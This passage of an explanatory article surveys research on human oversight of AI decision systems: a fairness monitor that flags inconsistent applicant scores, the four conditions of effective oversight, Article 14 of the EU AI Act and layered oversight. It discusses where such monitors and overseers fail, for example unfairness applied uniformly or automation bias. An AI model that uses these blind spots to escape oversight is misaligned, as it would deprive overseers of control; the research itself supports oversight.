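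Dwork's rule also covers every pair of conceivable people, which is far too many to check while applications come in. The new version checks only pairs that include an actual applicant, though the other person can be invented. Comparing actual applicants only with each other would be simpler still, but an applicant could then discover unfair treatment only if somebody suitable applied in the same year. It is always possible to invent someone suitable, although some invented applicants will be so implausible that the comparison means little.

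For an actual applicant a and an invented applicant s, the fairness score is

F(a, s) = f(d_in(a, s)) − d_out(P(a), P(s)),

or the permitted gap minus the actual gap. Suppose two applicants are so similar that their results may differ by at most 5 points, but the program puts them 15 points apart. The fairness score is 5 − 15 = −10. Dividing by the limit gives a normalised score of −2, which means that the gap is three times as large as it should be. If the gap were only 2 points, the normalised score would be 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

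The fairness monitor searches for the invented applicant with the lowest fairness score until time runs out. It then shows the human overseer the real applicant's result, the normalised score and the invented applicant for comparison. Unlike the test for cars, it doesn't need a rough model built from road trips, because it can query the scoring program as often as needed.

### Three alerts among 4,096 applicants

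Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an invented university, where a program scores applicants for a doctorate in computer science on the ranking of their last university, their grades and a standardised test. An employee, Unica, rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. She cannot examine all 4,096 applications closely, but the monitor gives only three of them a negative fairness score.

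Alexa's score is so low that Unica would normally reject her. Her invented counterpart would still be considered, although he differs from her only in that his university ranks one place lower. Unica finds out that Alexa's university, unlike his, has mostly students of colour. She has found an unfair score and perhaps racial discrimination.

John has an average score, while his counterpart's is much lower. Unica checks his file, which lists an infamous online university, poor grades and a test result of 13 per cent. She concludes that the program scored him too high and rejects him. Eugene has a top score and his counterpart an average one. Unica suspects that he does not deserve it, but he would remain a candidate either way, so she changes nothing.

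The monitor can show that two scores are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The same kind of alert can therefore help Alexa and hurt John, depending only on what Unica finds when she investigates. It also matters that Biewer and colleagues chose to have only three alerts in their example, because a real program might produce hundreds. If it did, they say, Unica should have the program suspended until somebody knows the reason.

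The monitor could miss an applicant as weak as John if the program gave equally generous scores to everyone similar to him. The same limitation applies to the car that pollutes on every drive and to Hermanns's example of the 50 unusual applicants whom a program judges wrongly. If the program gives equally bad scores to everyone who counts as similar to them, the monitor raises no alert. It raises one only if the distance function places some of the 50 close to applicants to whom the program gives good scores.

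### What the philosophers, lawyers and psychologist added

Biewer and Hermanns published an earlier version of the falsification method in 2022. Baum, Sterz, three legal scholars from Dresden and the psychologist Markus Langer joined them for the longer article, which added the university example and an assessment from each discipline.

An alert does not prove discrimination. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without a justifying reason. The monitor can detect a difference in treatment, but nobody knows how to express every justifying reason in a formula, so a person has to judge each case. A fair decision can also follow from an unfair score. For example, a program may mark down an excellent applicant because of her age, while the employer rightly rejects her because he knows she forged her diploma. The program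 is still unfair and will also mark down the next applicant of her age.

The philosophical assessment again uses the epistemic condition from "Ethics for Nerds". Without help, Unica cannot know whether the program is unfair, so she should not be held responsible for the injustice she passes on. The monitor gives her some of this knowledge and therefore some of the responsibility. But she does not choose f or the distances. Biewer and colleagues hold that developers have a duty to make these choices in a morally acceptable way, and that authorities and certifiers who can enforce a good choice have duties too. This seems right, since Unica could otherwise be blamed for an unfair decision that the monitor did not flag because somebody else had set the limit too high.

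The lawyers point out that a person who claims discrimination normally has to prove it, which is very difficult when the decision involves a complex program. Under European Court of Justice case law, the burden of proof can shift to the other side if there is initial evidence and the person would otherwise have no effective remedy. An alert could provide this evidence. However, Biewer and colleagues suggest restricting access to the results, because applicants could learn from their invented counterparts how to adjust their data for a better score. Alexa may then never learn of the evidence that would help her in court. Releasing the results only after the decision would partly solve this, although applicants could still use them the following year.

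EU law bans discrimination by private parties only in certain areas and on certain grounds, partly because it respects people's freedom to choose their contracts, even for irrational reasons. The lawyers see no reason to extend this freedom to a program that has merely picked up a prejudice from data, and they suggest considering a broader ban for such programs.

From a psychological perspective, the monitor should help overseers notice problems and learn when to rely on the program. But they may mistake the absence of an alert for proof of fairness.

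### What a score proves, and who decides what is similar

A negative fairness score proves that the program violates the agreed limits, because the monitor has found a pair of inputs that breaks them. A positive score does not prove that the program stays within the limits, since the search may have run out of time before finding such a pair. The monitor also detects only unfairness between individuals that the scoring program itself introduces. It cannot detect that an applicant's data are wrong, that she never had access to a good school or that Unica is prejudiced.

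Choosing the distances is a deeper problem. For cars, one can subtract one speed from another, but for applicants somebody has to decide how many test points are worth one place in a university ranking, and whether the ranking should count at all. The alert about Alexa depends on treating neighbouring universities as nearly the same. If the designers had given great weight to a university's reputation among professors, the two applicants might have counted as very different, and Unica would have rejected Alexa without a second look. The tool can thus contain the same prejudice it is supposed to find in the scoring program. Biewer and colleagues admit that they have no general method for choosing f and the distances, and say that several disciplines will have to work on it together.

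Biewer, Baum and colleagues call the university a toy example and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use. They planned studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without it, but no results seem to have appeared, so it is still unclear whether the monitor would help someone like Unica. They published the journal version of their manuscript in 2025 under the same title, *Software doping analysis for human oversight*.

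Finkbeiner, who co-wrote the first definitions of software doping, now works on fairness monitoring at CISPA, a research centre in Saarbrücken. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a working tool that monitors decision systems in areas such as lending, hiring and criminal justice, and displays the results as they change. It uses RTLola, the monitoring language that the group had used to test car emissions on a phone. The new version can handle conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a member of a certain group gets a loan. It can therefore compare whole groups, which the monitor for single applicants cannot do by itself. Biewer and colleagues had suggested recording that monitor's alerts over time to see whether some groups receive more of them.

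In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), different people divide the tasks that Unica would have had to do alone. Some staff check individual applicants, for instance for an accent that the software may not understand, while others watch for shifts between groups. A third team judges whether the problems they report are matters of fairness.

The best evidence from practice comes from *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study that tested fairness dashboards for hiring with real production data. Calculating the fairness measures was easier than making sure that developers, sales staff and clients read the results correctly and drew the right conclusions. The study also found that no fixed threshold suits every context, so even with a finished tool, somebody has to choose the thresholds and defend them.

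## What does the group say a person needs in order to oversee an AI system?

According to Hermanns, Baum, Sterz and their co-authors, an overseer must be able to change what the system does, know enough to tell when a change is needed, be in control of her own actions and want to prevent harm. They published this account in 2024, after philosophers, lawyers and psychologists had worked with Hermanns's group in two large research projects. The EU's AI Act contains rules on most of these points, but hardly any on the overseer's motives.

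### Two projects on systems that people can understand

The smaller project, Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), studied why people should want explanations from AI systems and whether the available techniques provide them. The Volkswagen Foundation's database lists a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December 2019. The main grant of €1,859,990 ran from May 2021 to May 2024, and the foundation lists the project as ended. According to its website, the project is based at the universities of Saarbrücken, Dortmund and Bayreuth.

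The philosopher Lena Kästner led the project, and Hermanns took part along with other philosophers, a legal scholar and the psychologist Markus Langer. Baum says in a Saarland University press release, *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, that the idea came from "Ethics for Nerds". While teaching the course, he and his colleagues noticed that many of society's demands on AI seemed to depend on explanations, but that nobody had shown exactly why.

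The larger project is the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2019. *TRR 248*, the DFG's description of the project, calls a system perspicuous if it can make its own workings explicit, which most current software cannot do. The researchers want to support this while engineers design a system, while it runs, and when somebody inspects it after a failure.

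Explainability is only one of the properties the group counts as perspicuity. In *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum* (2025), Baum distinguishes it from transparency, which means giving outsiders access to information such as the training data and the system's role in a decision. Even if an employer published all the data behind a hiring program, a rejected applicant might still not know why it rejected her. An explanation doesn't settle whether the output was right, though it often helps people find out.

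CPEC joins Saarland University with TU Dresden and several research institutes. According to TU Dresden, Hermanns was its spokesperson until the end of 2024, when Raimund Dachselt from Dresden took over and Hermanns became his deputy. When CPEC (2022) announced its second funding period, which began in January 2023, it added a "societal dimension" to the research programme and named Langer and the Dresden lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg among the new principal investigators. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DFG approved a third and last period, worth about €13 million, for 2027 to 2030. About a hundred researchers now take part.

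Hermanns and Lauber-Rönsberg head the part of CPEC that brings law and ethics into research on human oversight. CERTAIN's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk* lists Baum alongside Hermanns as a contact for it, so Baum still works with the group on this topic.

### Why Herbert needs an explanation

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, because she is a black woman. Herbert is clearly to blame. But if a fully automated program ranks April last for the same reason, no person has excluded her, and perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

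Baum and colleagues object to blaming the developers instead, since perhaps nobody could have foreseen the discrimination. And if only the developers had to answer for it, the many employers who use the program would have little reason to be careful. Baum and colleagues therefore think a person should often make the final decision, with the program only giving advice.

This does not close the gap by itself. Under the epistemic condition, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April's application, but perhaps not for discriminating against her if he cannot know why she came last. If he learns that her postcode lowered her score, he can ask whether a postcode is a good reason to reject anybody, and he has to answer for the decision if he still rejects her.

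Baum and colleagues therefore favour explanations that give the system's reasons, so that Herbert can weigh them against his own when he disagrees with it. They recognise that it is hard to fit such explanations to AI systems. An explanation that sounds like a reason but does not reflect how the program reached its result could make Herbert more confident but no better informed.

### Four conditions and a stop button

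Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who can usually influence its operation or effects. They take its main aim to be reducing risks. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she has

- causal power: she can make enough of a difference to the system or its effects;
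- epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues mention a factory robot with a stop button. If a worker steps into the path of the robot's arm, and the supervisor sees him and halts the arm by pressing the button, she meets all four conditions.

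If the button's cable has come loose, the arm keeps moving when the supervisor presses the button, so she lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. A working button that halts the whole production line is a real option, even if people are reluctant to use it.

If the button works but a pillar hides the worker, the supervisor lacks epistemic access. She must know that someone is in danger and that the button will help. If the arm drops its load when it stops, she must know that too. She does not need to know how the software plans the arm's movements.

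The supervisor might also see the worker and have a seizure before she can act. Or her job might be so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. In both cases she lacks self-control. Hitting the button by reflex doesn't show a lack of self-control, because Sterz and colleagues count even such a split-second reaction as a decision.

Finally, she might see the worker and have a working button but not press it because a stoppage would cost her a bonus, in which case only her intentions are at fault.

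In the first three failures she has an excuse, because she could not stop the arm, did not know about the danger or was not in control of herself. In the last case she has no excuse and is plainly to blame. Sterz and colleagues accordingly treat the first three conditions as a definition of moral responsibility, drawing on earlier philosophical accounts:

responsibility = causal power + epistemic access + self-control

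effectiveness = responsibility + fitting intentions

A racist who oversees a university's admissions program and overrides the high scores of applicants of colour is therefore fully responsible but ineffective. A well-meaning overseer who is ineffective must fail to meet one of the first three conditions, so she is not responsible.

The 2024 definition limits a hope that Hermanns expressed in his interview with Steffen. He said that current technology makes it almost impossible to free a program that screens university applicants from discrimination. He added that if a qualified person oversees the program, responsibility can pass to that person, and familiar legal remedies such as insurance and compensation work again. Under the 2024 definition, a university can transfer moral responsibility only if it gives the person it appoints real influence and enough information, for instance through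 the group's fairness monitor. Legal responsibility may follow other rules, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating the two.

The definition deals less well with negligence. If the supervisor does not notice the worker because she is looking at her phone, she lacks "sufficient knowledge", so on a literal reading she is not responsible, though she obviously should be. One could say that she had access to the knowledge and chose not to use it, or that she is responsible for picking up the phone, but the definition would have to include this.

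### Time pressure, automation bias and role conflicts

Sterz and colleagues also give a table of sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers, showing which conditions each usually affects. Some factors concern the system's design, and others the person or the workplace.

Time pressure can undermine two conditions, epistemic access and causal power. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may lack epistemic access because she cannot work out what is wrong in time. If she has only a split second to override an output, she may lack causal power because she acts too late, even if she knows exactly what to do.

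Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for further information. It can affect every condition except causal power, and it is especially likely when the system is good. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and a proper check takes five minutes, an overseer would need more than 83 hours to check all 1,000 and find the one mistake, so it is rational for her to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, she may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A partial remedy is to make her think about each case before she sees the program's answer, although people like such systems less.

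A role conflict affects only the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and make sure the hiring program is fair. If he can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable, his two duties conflict. Giving one of the duties to someone else might solve this, but better software would not.

Some factors can either help or hinder oversight. People who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but an overseer who must file a report after every override may prefer to let a bad output stand. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that some links in their table depend on the context and that others still need a lot of empirical research.

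### Can people do this job at all?

Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, doubts that people can oversee algorithms reliably. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that people often miss a system's errors, sometimes override correct outputs, and do not consistently improve with training or better information. Rules that require oversight may therefore mainly help to legitimise flawed systems. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. It is also ironic to rely on humans to catch a system's errors when developers often build such systems to avoid human mistakes.

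Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught errors in some studies. They also point to a method in which the computer proposes a set of answers with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the computer uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions.

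But this is a weak example of oversight, because nobody reviews the cases with a single answer, and the person cannot choose an answer outside the set when the right one is missing. The method shows that people and computers can divide work well, which is compatible with Green's doubts.

A better reply is that the definition does not assume that many people meet its four conditions, so Green could accept all of it and still conclude that effective overseers are rare. Sterz and colleagues say they want to help both critics and supporters of oversight, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clarified what would make it effective.

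The definition is also deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting". A robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions program it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its advice and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her context, but they leave open how to determine what is enough.

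This vagueness makes the definition hard to test. Sterz and colleagues argue that people can usually reduce a risk reliably only if they meet the four conditions, which would make the conditions necessary. But the definition also treats them as sufficient, so an overseer can count as effective before anyone has checked whether accidents became rarer. If accidents did not become rarer, one could always say that she knew too little. A factory owner deciding whether to pay for a supervisor would learn more from the accident figures than from this definition. Sterz and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, though they planned empirical studies.

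### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Sterz and colleagues match these rules with their own conditions roughly as follows.

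| Condition | Closest rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe halt. Deployers must give them the necessary authority. |
| Epistemic access | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence and training. |
| Self-control | Overseers can decide not to use the system, and they remain aware of automation bias. |
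| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent, though penalties give companies a reason to comply. |

Sterz and colleagues worked with a version of the Act that the European Parliament had approved but the Council had not yet adopted. The five abilities are the same in the final Act, as reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and university admissions.

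Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven. A stop button is a concrete requirement, but "properly understand" is vague. The list includes automation bias but no other bias, and it leaves out exhaustion and lack of motivation. It also covers only the system's output, although an overseer who reads a score correctly may not notice that the program has scored the wrong person's file.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that courts and standards bodies use the four conditions to put the list in order. Judges will need some definition of effective oversight, because following the official technical standards creates only a presumption that a company complies. But they admit that their account is abstract too. A judge could use it to decide which questions to ask, but would still have to decide how much knowledge or power is enough.

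One rule in Article 14 offers some protection against an overseer with bad intentions, although Sterz and colleagues do not discuss it. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A dishonest overseer therefore cannot confirm a false match alone. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

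### From able overseers to less harm

In the 2025 article on compliance, Langer, Baum and Veronika Lazar examine how anyone could check whether oversight works. They keep the 2024 account's division into technical, individual and environmental factors, but focus on testing for effective oversight rather than defining it. Langer and Baum had helped to write the 2024 account, and Lazar works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Hermanns and Sterz are not co-authors of the 2025 article.

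They compare two ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. This is cheap, but the overseer may still fail to press the button in time. Alternatively, testers could have overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they notice its errors and intervene correctly. In the factory, a tester could push a dummy into the arm's path in the fourth hour of a shift. Such tests need experts and money, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new test.

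Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a company may meet every item on the checklist while its overseers miss most errors, so it would also be useful to occasionally test companies with perfect checklists.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in the summer of 2025. Its twenty authors include Baum, Langer and Dachselt, but again neither Hermanns nor Sterz. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which answers the objection about accident figures. Overseers must still meet the 2024 conditions, since they need knowledge to monitor a system and influence, skill and willingness to intervene. But being responsible and having fitting intentions is no longer enough to make an overseer effective, because such an overseer may still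 fail to reduce harm.

The framework suggests dividing oversight between several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a mistake in one patient's report, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. Each may then assume that somebody else is watching. The researchers found this risk with just two overseers when they applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring case. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear duties, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

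They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact. For these systems, they suggest building in limits before deployment.
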